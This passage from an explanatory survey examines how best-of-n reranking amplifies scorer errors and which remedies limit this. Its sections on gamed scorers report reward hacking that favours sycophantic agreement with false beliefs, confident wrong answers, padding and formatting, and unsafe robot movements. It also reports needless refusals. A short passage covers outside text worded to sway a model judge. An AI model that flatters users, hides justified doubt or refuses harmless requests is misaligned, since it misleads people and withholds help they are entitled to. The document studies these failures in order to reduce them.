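With a different filter, ShieldGemma, and Beaver as the reward model, unsafe selections rose from 12.1% with one candidate to 14.8% with 256. The standard errors are about one percentage point, so this increase is weaker evidence by itself, but the two causes of unsafe selections changed in the same way as before. The share of prompts on which only unsafe replies passed the filter fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, while the share on which an unsafe reply outscored the safe ones rose from zero to 13.8%. These figures exclude prompts on which the filter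 blocked every reply, which fell from 14% of prompts with one candidate to about 1% with 256. If those prompts count as safe, unsafe selections rose from roughly 10% of all prompts to 15%.

All the prompts came from collections meant to provoke harmful replies, so ordinary users would see different rates. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and a reward model could favour the replies that the classifier mislabels. But the comparison between Beaver and Skywork is unusually well controlled, because only the ranking changed.

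### A remedy that limits amplification

Wachi and colleagues propose choosing among the passing candidates partly at random, so that no single reply can dominate. Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, first clips extreme rewards to a fixed range. It then gives each passing candidate the weight

$$w_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\tilde r_i - k}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\tilde r_i$ is the clipped reward and $k$ is a cut-off chosen so that the weights average 1. The system picks a candidate with probability proportional to its weight. A large $\beta$ makes the choice almost uniform, and a small one brings it close to ordinary best-of-n.

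If the clipped rewards span a range $R$, no weight can exceed $1 + R/\beta$. The chance of returning an unsafe reply is therefore at most $1 + R/\beta$ times the share of unsafe replies among those that pass, however many candidates the system draws. In the simulation, with $R = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, the limit is five times that share, or 12.5%, and the measured rate never exceeded 2.4%. With $\beta = 0.02$, the measured rate reached 15% at 8,192 candidates.

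In the experiment with Qwen, the method kept the rate of unsafe selections closer to that of random choice when Beaver ranked the replies. With Skywork it did worse than plain best-of-n, returning unsafe replies 8.7% of the time at n = 256 compared with 6.8%. Skywork tended to rank safe replies higher, and the method lost part of that advantage by following the ranking less closely. The method cannot identify which passing replies are unsafe, so it limits the harm from a bad ranking but makes selections less safe when the ranking is good.

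### Robots with a task score and a safety score

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) tested what happens when errors affect the task score and the safety score together. They used a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. They ran it in simulation on 60 household tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching a nearby hand.

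At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A scorer simulated each one and returned a safety score from −1 to 0 and a task score from −1 to 1. Each score had a weight of 0.5 in the utility. The robot carried out five steps of the winning sequence, then the process repeated.

The researchers introduced errors into the scorer's simulation and left the robot's actual environment unchanged. One kind added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table averages results over the three kinds of error, with ten attempts at each task per setting.

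| | Task completed safely | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, scorer with errors | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, perfect scorer | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selection with a faulty scorer still helped. It achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

Results on some groups of tasks got worse as n grew. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulation, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group after seeing the results, which exaggerates such a pattern, but it remained when they increased the number of attempts from 10 to 18 per task. The predicted score of the chosen movements fell as well, so this is not a clear case of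 overoptimisation. Overoptimisation is clearer in a task with a frying pan and noisy positions, where the predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between n = 5 and n = 75, while the accurate score of the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

The robot can choose an unsafe movement even when the scorer predicts the violation, because a high task score can outweigh the safety penalty. This can happen even with a perfect scorer. A filter that removes every candidate predicted to be unsafe prevents it, but cannot catch violations that the scorer fails to predict. Khattar and colleagues tested this with such a filter, ranking the remaining candidates by task score. With noisy positions, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

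Part of this rise may come from how the researchers counted. For n = 5, they left out 268 decisions where none of the first five candidates looked safe, but for n = 75 they left out none. With the other two errors, the number of unsafe movements that the scorer failed to predict also rose as n grew, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42, and this counting problem does not affect those totals.

### Changing the weights

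It seems sensible to give a less reliable score less weight. Suppose helpfulness and safety are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the helpfulness scorer is exact while the safety scorer makes errors with a standard deviation of 2. With equal weights, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 replies improves each objective by 0.72 on average, compared with 1.25 if both scorers were exact. The safety scorer's errors reduce the gain in helpfulness too, because they widen the spread of the safety scores, which gives those scores more influence on the ranking.

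The weights that maximize the sum of the two objectives give the safety score a fifth of the weight of helpfulness. Helpfulness then improves by 1.61, but safety by only 0.32. The total is better, but a developer who cares mainly about safety has lost more than half of the safety gain.

Khattar and colleagues found something similar when they fitted new weights for each kind of error to maximise the accurate score of the selected movements. The table compares the original equal weights with the fitted ones at n = 75, using a softened form of selection for both.

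| Error in the scorer | Fitted weights (safety, task) | Task completed safely | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions | 0, 8.4 | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 6.8, 5.4 | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 5.8, 12.1 | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

When positions were noisy, safety was mismeasured and the fit gave it no weight, which had the same effect as leaving it out. The fitted weights helped a little when the arm responded too strongly, but made both outcomes worse when it responded too weakly. They worked well on the hardest tasks near human hands, where safe completions at n = 75 rose from 34 to 43 out of 50.

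The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the balance between the two scores, because the new weights also changed how strongly the system favoured the top candidates. For the two arm errors, the researchers fitted the weights on only 90 decisions from three tasks, so a larger sample might give better weights. But no weighting can correct for a scorer that predicts no violation for an unsafe movement, because that movement already has the highest possible safety score.

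### Utilities that reward needless refusal

A utility can also make the opposite mistake of ranking a refusal above a helpful answer to a harmless question. Refusals are a risk for rerankers because they score very well on safety and the base model often writes them. If the model refuses a harmless question 10% of the time and the utility ranks refusals first, best-of-16 refuses 81% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if the model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and the utility ranks refusals last, best-of-16 complies 81% of the time.

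Scorers disagree on how to rank refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote five replies to each of a set of questions that could have innocent or malicious motives: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something related, general information without usable details ("partial compliance") and a full answer. Five reward models and GPT-4o, as a judge, scored the replies, and 480 people rated a selection of them after reading a motive they were asked to imagine as their own.

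People liked full answers best, followed by partial compliance, which had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on measures such as satisfaction. The scorers often ranked partial compliance below every kind of refusal, and several ranked a flat refusal first when the prompt stated a malicious motive. But on another set of questions that sounded harmful, two of the reward models ranked full answers first whatever the motive. Swapping one of these scorers for another could therefore turn a reranker that refuses too often into one that complies too often.

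These ratings don't measure true quality, since people preferred full answers even when they were imagining a malicious motive. Partial compliance, as the researchers define it, is deliberately vague and doesn't admit to holding anything back, so a scorer that marks it down for this isn't obviously wrong. Zheng and colleagues did not run best-of-n, but the scorers' rankings determine which of the five replies it would return.

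Safety measurements alone don't reveal needless refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares several defenses against attacks. With one of them, only 5.46% of attacks succeeded, but the model's average refusal rate on three benchmarks for needless refusal was 75.96%.

Needless refusals are hard to correct after the model has written them. *RISA* (2026) describes a system that inspects a reply and decides whether to intervene. In a test on harmless prompts, it corrected 22 of 52 refusals on one benchmark and 6 of 20 on another. Raising its threshold for refusing reduced needless refusals slightly but could make the system less safe on harmful prompts. The best threshold differed between models.

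Reranking can help here because the base model may already be able to produce a helpful reply. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that even when a model was very likely to begin with a refusal, its candidates for the next word still included words that would begin an answer. Drawing several replies makes it more likely that at least one will begin with such a word, but the utility must then rank that answer above the refusals.

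One option is to score refusal separately. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a training reward that averages a general reward model's score with a GPT-5-mini score that discourages refusal. GPT-5-mini rates replies from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for refusing even the safe parts of the request. A reranker could add this rating as another objective, with the scale reversed and adjusted to match the other scores. But this objective would also favour compliance with harmful prompts, so the system would first have to classify each prompt correctly.

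## How can a learned scorer be gamed?

Best-of-n can exploit a scorer's mistakes even when nobody intends it to. If a reward model scores bulleted lists slightly too high, best-of-n selects candidates with lists more often, so users see more of them, even though the base model has no information about the reward model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for how much selection changes any feature of the replies. Let $g$ be 1 for a reply with the feature and 0 for a reply without it. Selection multiplies each reply's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is its score percentile, and this factor averages 1 over the base model's replies. The share of replies with the feature therefore changes by

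$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\; n u^{n-1}\big),$$

exactly so if no two replies tie. Any feature that is over-represented among the highest-scoring replies becomes more common, whatever put it there.

Suppose half of the base model's replies contain a list, and a list raises the score by half a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed and the reranker picks the highest-scoring of n replies, about 63% of the picks contain a list at n = 4, 71% at n = 16 and 77% at n = 64. This is a problem only if lists improve the replies by less than they raise the score.

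### Length and formatting

People often prefer the longer of two replies, so a scorer can learn length as a shortcut. In the comparison data behind *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the preferred reply was the longer one in 58% of pairs, so a scorer that only counted words would be right that often. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for this shortcut with pairs in which the reply people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting.

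Best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length of replies in AlpacaFarm in 2023, but some newer reward models are biased against long replies. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct answer of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance in the first comparison but usually picked the padded answer in the second. Several newer ones did worse when the correct answer was padded, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

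With 64 candidates per prompt on general instructions, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 across the five models. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, a correlation of that size shifts the average length of the top-scoring reply by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The correlation over a whole test set can be much higher (0.61 for the DeBERTa model), but it mixes replies to different prompts, which best-of-n never compares.

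The bias towards formatting looks stronger, although it is harder to say how much of it is a mistake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The reward models tested gave the version with a list or similar structure the higher score 89.5% of the time, and the wordier version the higher score 60.1% of the time. But people liked structure too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, where the reward models preferred the exaggerated version much more often than people did.

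Human voters also favour formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses a French website where people choose between two models' replies. Replies with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which models wrote the replies and for other formatting. In an otherwise even contest, that is a 54% chance of winning. The increase in odds for lists was 6.6%. These are correlations, so the result for bold text may partly reflect something else that voters liked about those replies.

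Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, showed how easily such a bias gets into a scorer. They added pairs to a reward model's training data in which only the preferred reply had bold text. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the model chose the bold version of otherwise identical replies 88% of the time, up from 57.5%. They also say that best-of-n can easily exploit such a bias, because changing a reply's format is usually easier than improving its quality.

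Scorers can also favour the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues found that scores correlated weakly with how characteristic a reply was of a particular model. The correlation averaged about 0.1, but for some models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. If a developer draws candidates from two base models, one may therefore win too often because of its style.

### Confident tone

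Reward models tend to penalise a reply for admitting doubt, even when the doubt is justified. Fein and colleagues took short answers and added an opening saying the writer was not entirely sure. All five reward models they tested tended to score a wrong answer higher without this opening. When only the correct answer had the opening, their accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

A confident mistake can therefore outscore a correct reply that hedges. The arithmetic for lists also applies to features that lower the score. If half of the candidates hedge and hedging lowers a reply's score by half a standard deviation, only about 23% of the winners at n = 64 will hedge.

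The reward models were also poor at matching confidence to accuracy. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers. The correlation between the confidence level a reward model favoured and the correctness of its own choice was 0.35 at best, and about zero for the DeBERTa model.

Suppressing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model with a penalty for each token. The replies became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the length penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed. A length penalty in a reranker could have a similar effect if the base model's shorter replies are also its more confident ones. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence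 and sycophancy together, on replies that come from best-of-n or a trained model, not just on a fixed test set.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It includes flattery, which may be harmless, and agreement with false beliefs, which is usually harmful.

Model judges seem especially susceptible to flattery. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic of two replies about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models were close to the human rate.

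Reward models can also favor answers that agree with a user's false beliefs. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question and checked whether each reward model scored that answer highest. They tested each model only on questions it got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
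| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The newer models are clearly better than DeBERTa, which agreed with users about equally often whether the users were right or wrong. But even the best of them switched away from a correct choice on nearly a quarter of the questions. Size and age don't fully explain the differences, since the two Llama-based models are equally large and one switched almost twice as often as the other.

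### The 2023 experiment with Claude 2's reward model

The best-known test of sycophancy under best-of-n used the reward model that Anthropic had trained for its chatbot Claude 2. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first looked for a cause in the human comparisons in the reward model's training data, which also included other data. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. People were more likely to choose replies that were truthful or that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

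The researchers then drew 32 replies to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and applied best-of-n with n from 1 to 32. They ranked the same replies with the Claude 2 reward model, both as it was and with a short exchange added before each conversation. In that exchange, the user asked for truthful replies and the assistant agreed. Only the scorer's instructions changed, so any difference in the winners comes from the scoring.

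The ordinary reward model consistently chose more sycophantic replies than the instructed one, but it didn't always make the base model more sycophantic. As n grew, the chosen replies became less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. According to the researchers' summary, only feedback sycophancy rose, meaning that the assistant's comments on a piece of writing depended more on what the user seemed to think of it.

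In a second, much harsher experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and graded their difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. They told the base model to write sycophantic replies, drew 4,096 for each misconception, and had Claude 2 check whether the top-scoring reply refuted the false belief. Selection still reduced sycophancy on average. For the hardest misconceptions, though, about 75% of the top-scoring replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% with an ideal scorer that always preferred truthful replies.

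The second figure implies that for about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, none of the 4,096 replies counted as truthful, so no scorer could have picked a truthful one. The other 50 percentage points come from the reward model ranking a sycophantic reply above the truthful ones.

The reward model erred more often when the truthful reply was brief. In 95% of cases, it scored a persuasive sycophantic reply, the best of 4,096, above a correction with no explanation. It did better when the correction included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so more comparisons from non-experts might not have fixed the problem.

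### Why sycophancy rose on some prompts and fell on others

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for these mixed results, using questions from the same research. For each question with a misleading hint or challenge from the user, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

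They then ran best-of-n on fresh replies from a different base model. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the rest. A developer who looks only at the overall average could therefore see sycophancy fall while it steadily rises on a third of the prompts.

The two sets of replies came from different instructions, so the agreeing replies may also have been warmer or more assertive, and the reward models may have responded to those traits. All three were older open models, including Beaver. The average score is also an imperfect guide when n is large, because only the highest-scoring replies matter then.

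### When the exploited feature becomes a habit

In the cases so far, the base model's replies vary by chance, and the scorer picks the wrong ones. Reranking limits this kind of gaming because choosing among n candidates can make a reply at most n times as common as it is in the base model's output, and the base model doesn't change between prompts.

The limit weakens if the developer fine-tunes the base model on the winners and then reranks again. Suppose the model learns to imitate best-of-16 perfectly. Each new candidate is then equivalent to the winner of 16 old ones, so the best of 16 new candidates is equivalent to the best of 256 old ones. After $k$ rounds of best-of-$n$ with the same scorer, the result is equivalent to best-of-$n^k$ from the original model.

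If one reply in 1,000 has the fault from the earlier example and always scores highest, the chance of returning a faulty reply rises from 1.6% in the first round of best-of-16 to 23% in the second and 98% in the third. Real training doesn't imitate the winners perfectly, so the chance could rise more slowly. It could also rise faster in some cases, because training may spread the fault to prompts where the model never produced it before.

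Zhang and colleagues saw such a habit develop after one round of training. They drew five replies from Llama 3 8B to each of about 59,000 prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and used DPO to train Llama on the best and worst reply to each prompt. Llama then used more bold text and lists, even in replies generated without reranking. This happened even with a reward model whose training data contained no examples of those formats, so filtering the data had not removed the bias.

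Training and selection also had different effects in Sharma and colleagues' work, where repeating the user's mistakes became less common under best-of-n selection but more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning with the same reward model. This isn't a clean comparison, because the two tests started from different models and some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning began.

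Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The tendency to give up an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the raw pretrained models but present in every version with further training. When the user proposed an alternative, most of the further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This fits a learned habit, but it doesn't show that training on winners caused it.

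Habits like these leave a reranker with fewer good replies to choose from. If the base model gives in to a mistaken user in 95% of its replies, a batch of four candidates will contain only such replies 81% of the time, and even a reranker with a perfect scorer must return one of them.

### Text written to sway a model judge

A third kind of gaming does involve intent. Some of the text a model judge reads may come from an outsider with an interest in the result, for instance when a candidate quotes a web page or a document. Because the judge is a language model, its verdict can be influenced by how that text is worded as well as by the facts it contains.

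The n-fold limit gives less protection here because it applies to the base model's replies to a given prompt, and outside text is often part of that prompt. If the outside text makes an otherwise rare reply common, that reply may fill most of the batch before any selection.

Even ordinary formatting can sway a judge. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of replies that were identical except for one feature, such as bold text, emojis or links. It favoured the version with the feature between 76% and 90% of the time, depending on the feature. They also found cases in which better formatting led GPT-4 to choose the reply with worse content. Nobody had written those replies to deceive the judge, so a deliberate attempt may have a larger effect. Newer judges may be less easily swayed by formatting.

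## Can the scores be made safer to maximise?

A developer can make a score safer to maximise while still returning the top-scoring candidate. The best-tested ways are to combine several scorers and to lower the scores of unfamiliar replies. Both reduced overoptimisation in experiments, but neither reliably removes an error that all the scorers share.

### Combining several scorers

An ensemble is a group of scorers that rate the same candidates. If only one of them overrates a reply, the others can outweigh it. In this invented example, a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and three reward models score three candidates. The first model gives far too much credit for headings.

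| Candidate | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with headings | 5.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **2.7** | 1.5 | 1.26 |
| Short, with storage tips | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | **2.23** |
| One plain sentence | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.00 |

Each rule picks a different winner. The mean picks the reply with headings, because a single score of 5.1 raises its average above the others. The minimum picks the plain sentence, which no scorer rates highly or poorly. The last rule subtracts half the variance of the three scores, a measure of how much the scorers disagree, and picks the reply with storage tips.

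Taking the minimum score makes sense only if the scorers use the same scale, but reward models have an arbitrary zero point. If one model's scores ran ten points lower than the others', its score would always be the minimum, and the ranking would depend on that model alone. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. Ranking by the mean score avoids the problem.

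Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the method of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large reward model replaces the human judge. They trained five scorers, each with 44 million parameters, on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. In one version, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

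With 12,500 candidates, the ensembles returned replies that scored about 30% higher than those chosen by single scorers when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. True quality did not fall when the ensembles used the minimum score or a variance penalty, but it eventually fell when they used the mean and the labels were noisy.

These gains were measured at a very large n, where the single scorers had already been overoptimised, so they should be smaller for a system that draws 16 candidates. The minimum and the variance penalty still helped even when the scorers had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the base model. Four or five scorers were enough. At the illustrative prices used earlier, scoring each candidate five times raises the cost of best-of-16 from $0.0352 to $0.048 per query.

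### When the scorers agree on the wrong reply

If all three scorers in the example had given 5.1 to the reply with headings, there would have been no disagreement to penalise, and that reply would have won under every rule.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how often scorers share errors like this. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version into five reward models. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. Yet two from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Reward models from the same run tended to overrate each other's winners.

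This suggests that the scorers in an ensemble should come from different pretraining runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge, the win rate was 85.3% for single scorers, 87.3% for ensembles from one pretraining run and 90% for ensembles from five runs. A separate language-model judge also preferred ensembles to single scorers, but on a dialogue task it found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble. Taking the mean of the scores was usually among the best ways to combine them, and taking the minimum was generally worse, possibly because these tests used at most 64 candidates, which calls for less caution than 12,500 candidates would.

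Scorers that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to maximise the ensemble's score, about half of the model's answers on the dialogue task were lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Best-of-n would also select for these errors, because they are in the scorers. The changes would probably be smaller with a reranker, since reinforcement learning moves a model much further than best-of-n does.

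A formula shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If $J$ scorers have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

As $J$ grows, this variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. In the earlier normal example, where quality and error each have a variance of 1, the reply chosen by best-of-16 with one scorer has an average quality of 1.25. Averaging five scorers with independent errors raises this to 1.61. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five scorers raise it only to 1.40, and adding more cannot raise it above 1.44.

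*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that scores can be made safer to maximise. It proves that gains on a learned score carry over to true quality if the two are close enough on the base model's replies, and it includes a theorem about how averaging reward models brings them closer. However, averaging works by cancelling errors, so it doesn't remove errors that the reward models share.

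Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a developer cannot detect errors shared by all the scorers from the scores alone. If every scorer adds an undeserved point for headings, the scores look exactly as they would if headings made replies a point better. To find the error, the developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as human judgement or a test. That measure also has errors, and its random noise looks just like an error that all the scorers share. Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest using two measures with unrelated errors, ideally two different kinds of measure, such as an exact test and a separate model judge.

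Their analysis also shows that disagreement between scorers can be harmless. Scorers with large but independent errors disagree a lot, but their mean may still be quite accurate. A variance penalty can therefore lower the scores of good replies for no benefit.

Recent studies suggest that model judges often make the same errors. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), larger panels level off at the equivalent of 2.3 to 3.1 independent votes, depending on the dataset, and judges beyond the fifth add almost nothing. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of a jury did not significantly beat the best single judge on any of seven test sets. The same paper examined 83 confident mistakes by a judging model called Jev, and the median verdict of three language models matched the wrong answer on 82 of them. In some of these cases the reference label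 may be wrong, since so many judges disagreed with it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the scores of four language models during training, three of them from different model families than the model being trained. Accuracy on school maths problems rose at first, then fell while the average score kept rising. *JuryProbe* (2026) treats agreement between judges as weak evidence on factual questions. When the risk of a shared mistake is high, its system checks a claim against evidence before accepting it.

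Developers can also build ensembles that use less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which the scorers share most of one network, or in which the developer averages the parameters of several reward models into one. But scorers that share a network probably make more of the same errors.

### Correcting a known bias

A developer who knows which feature inflates the scores can correct for it directly, as Wang and colleagues did when they removed the correlation between ArmoRM's ratings and verbosity.

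Removing the correlation between score and length can also remove deserved credit, because longer replies may really be better. Suppose each standard deviation of length adds $a$ to true quality, and the scorer adds an undeserved $b$. The score then rises by $a+b$, and removing the correlation subtracts all of it, although only $b$ was an error. A scorer that overrated long replies by $b$ now underrates them by $a$, which is a larger error if $a$ is greater than $b$.

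To estimate $b$ separately, a developer needs human judgements of replies that differ mainly in length, like the rewritten pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used in 2025. Even an accurate correction may have side effects, like the rise in confidence that Lamparth and colleagues saw when they penalised length.

Better preference data should reduce biases at the source. But Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that while examples of good replies are fairly easy to collect, no dataset can cover every kind of reply that might fool a scorer. They tested two small reward models from Skywork's second series, released in 2025. With both models, accuracy on school maths problems still rose and then fell as n grew. Larger models in the series might do better.

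### Penalising unfamiliar replies

The method that Yu and colleagues propose, called caution, lowers the scores of unfamiliar replies without anyone having to know what the scorer gets wrong. It works as follows:

1. The developer freezes the reward model and records its internal features for a reply, meaning the numbers that one of its middle layers computes.
2. The base model writes typical replies to a set of prompts, and a small network called the predictor learns to reproduce the reward model's features for them. This step needs no human labels.
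3. For each new candidate, the system compares the predictor's output with the actual features. A large error suggests that the reply is unfamiliar.
4. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward and returns the candidate with the highest result.

In symbols, with $T$ for the reward model's features and $P$ for the predictor's output, the utility is

$$U(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

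The name comes from "curiosity" in reinforcement learning, which uses the same kind of error as a reward to encourage exploration. The predictor must not be too good. A full-size predictor had about half the error of a lightweight one on typical replies, but using it led to lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues think the full-size predictor also became good at predicting the features of unfamiliar replies, so its errors no longer showed which replies were unfamiliar.

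The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and an older reward model, OASST, on school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The predictor was trained only on replies to GSM8K problems. For each method, the table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Score to maximise | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
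| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's figure of 15.5% is a relative gain that compares the new method at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. The paper's results show a small decline in accuracy after the peak, although the text describes accuracy as rising steadily with n.

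On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar reply worked best. This shows how badly the reward model performed there, but it doesn't show that the penalty detects correct reasoning. The GSM8K prompts asked for the final answer in a set format, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty helps to filter out replies that don't follow it. A simple format check might have achieved some of the same gain.

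The method can fail when the best reply is unusual. The predictor learns from the base model's replies, which aren't labelled as correct or incorrect, so the method can penalise a rare correct solution more than a common mistake. The best results came from giving the penalty a weight of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 means the reward alone and 1 means the penalty alone. If the reward gets the remaining weight, then at 0.8 a reply with a penalty one standard deviation higher than another's needs a reward more than four standard deviations higher to win.

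The main results don't show how many good answers the penalty loses in this way. The paper's theorem doesn't either, because it assumes that true quality depends only on features the scorer already judges correctly, so nothing unfamiliar in a reply can make it better. The loss is probably largest on requests for original ideas and on problems that the base model usually gets wrong.

### Declining to choose

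A system can also set a minimum score and return nothing if no candidate reaches it. This requires a score with a meaningful zero, which Rho and Lee obtain by letting annotators reject every reply. A customer-service chatbot could then pass the question to a person instead of sending the least bad answer.

A minimum of zero is too low when n is large. Suppose none of the replies to a hard prompt are acceptable, but 10% of them score above zero by mistake. The chance that at least one of 16 candidates does so is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold with n. If $F(s)$ is the share of replies to hard prompts that score $s$ or less, the threshold $\tau_n$ solves

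$$F(\tau_n)^n = F(0),$$

which keeps the chance of accepting the winner on such prompts the same as for a single reply. In the example, the threshold for 16 candidates moves from the 90th percentile of scores to the 99.3rd.

The film-review experiment compared two versions with ordinary best-of-32. Both versions drew 16 candidates, checked the best one against a threshold, and drew another 16 if it fell short. A reply counts as accepted if it scores above the threshold, which is zero for ordinary best-of-32.

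| | Best-of-32 | Rising threshold | Threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable reply, accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable reply, accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable reply, rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Unacceptable reply, rejected | 177 | 336 | 192 |

With the rising threshold, the system accepted 63 unacceptable replies instead of 210, which is the 70% fall in reliability failures that Rho and Lee report. But part of the fall came from accepting fewer replies overall. The system rejected 44% of its winners, most of which were acceptable. Among the replies it accepted, the share that were unacceptable fell by about half, from 12% to 5.6%.

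The paper's other main result, a 22% gain in speed, came from the version with a threshold of zero. That version cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds but accepted slightly more unacceptable replies than best-of-32, so a developer has to choose between the two gains.

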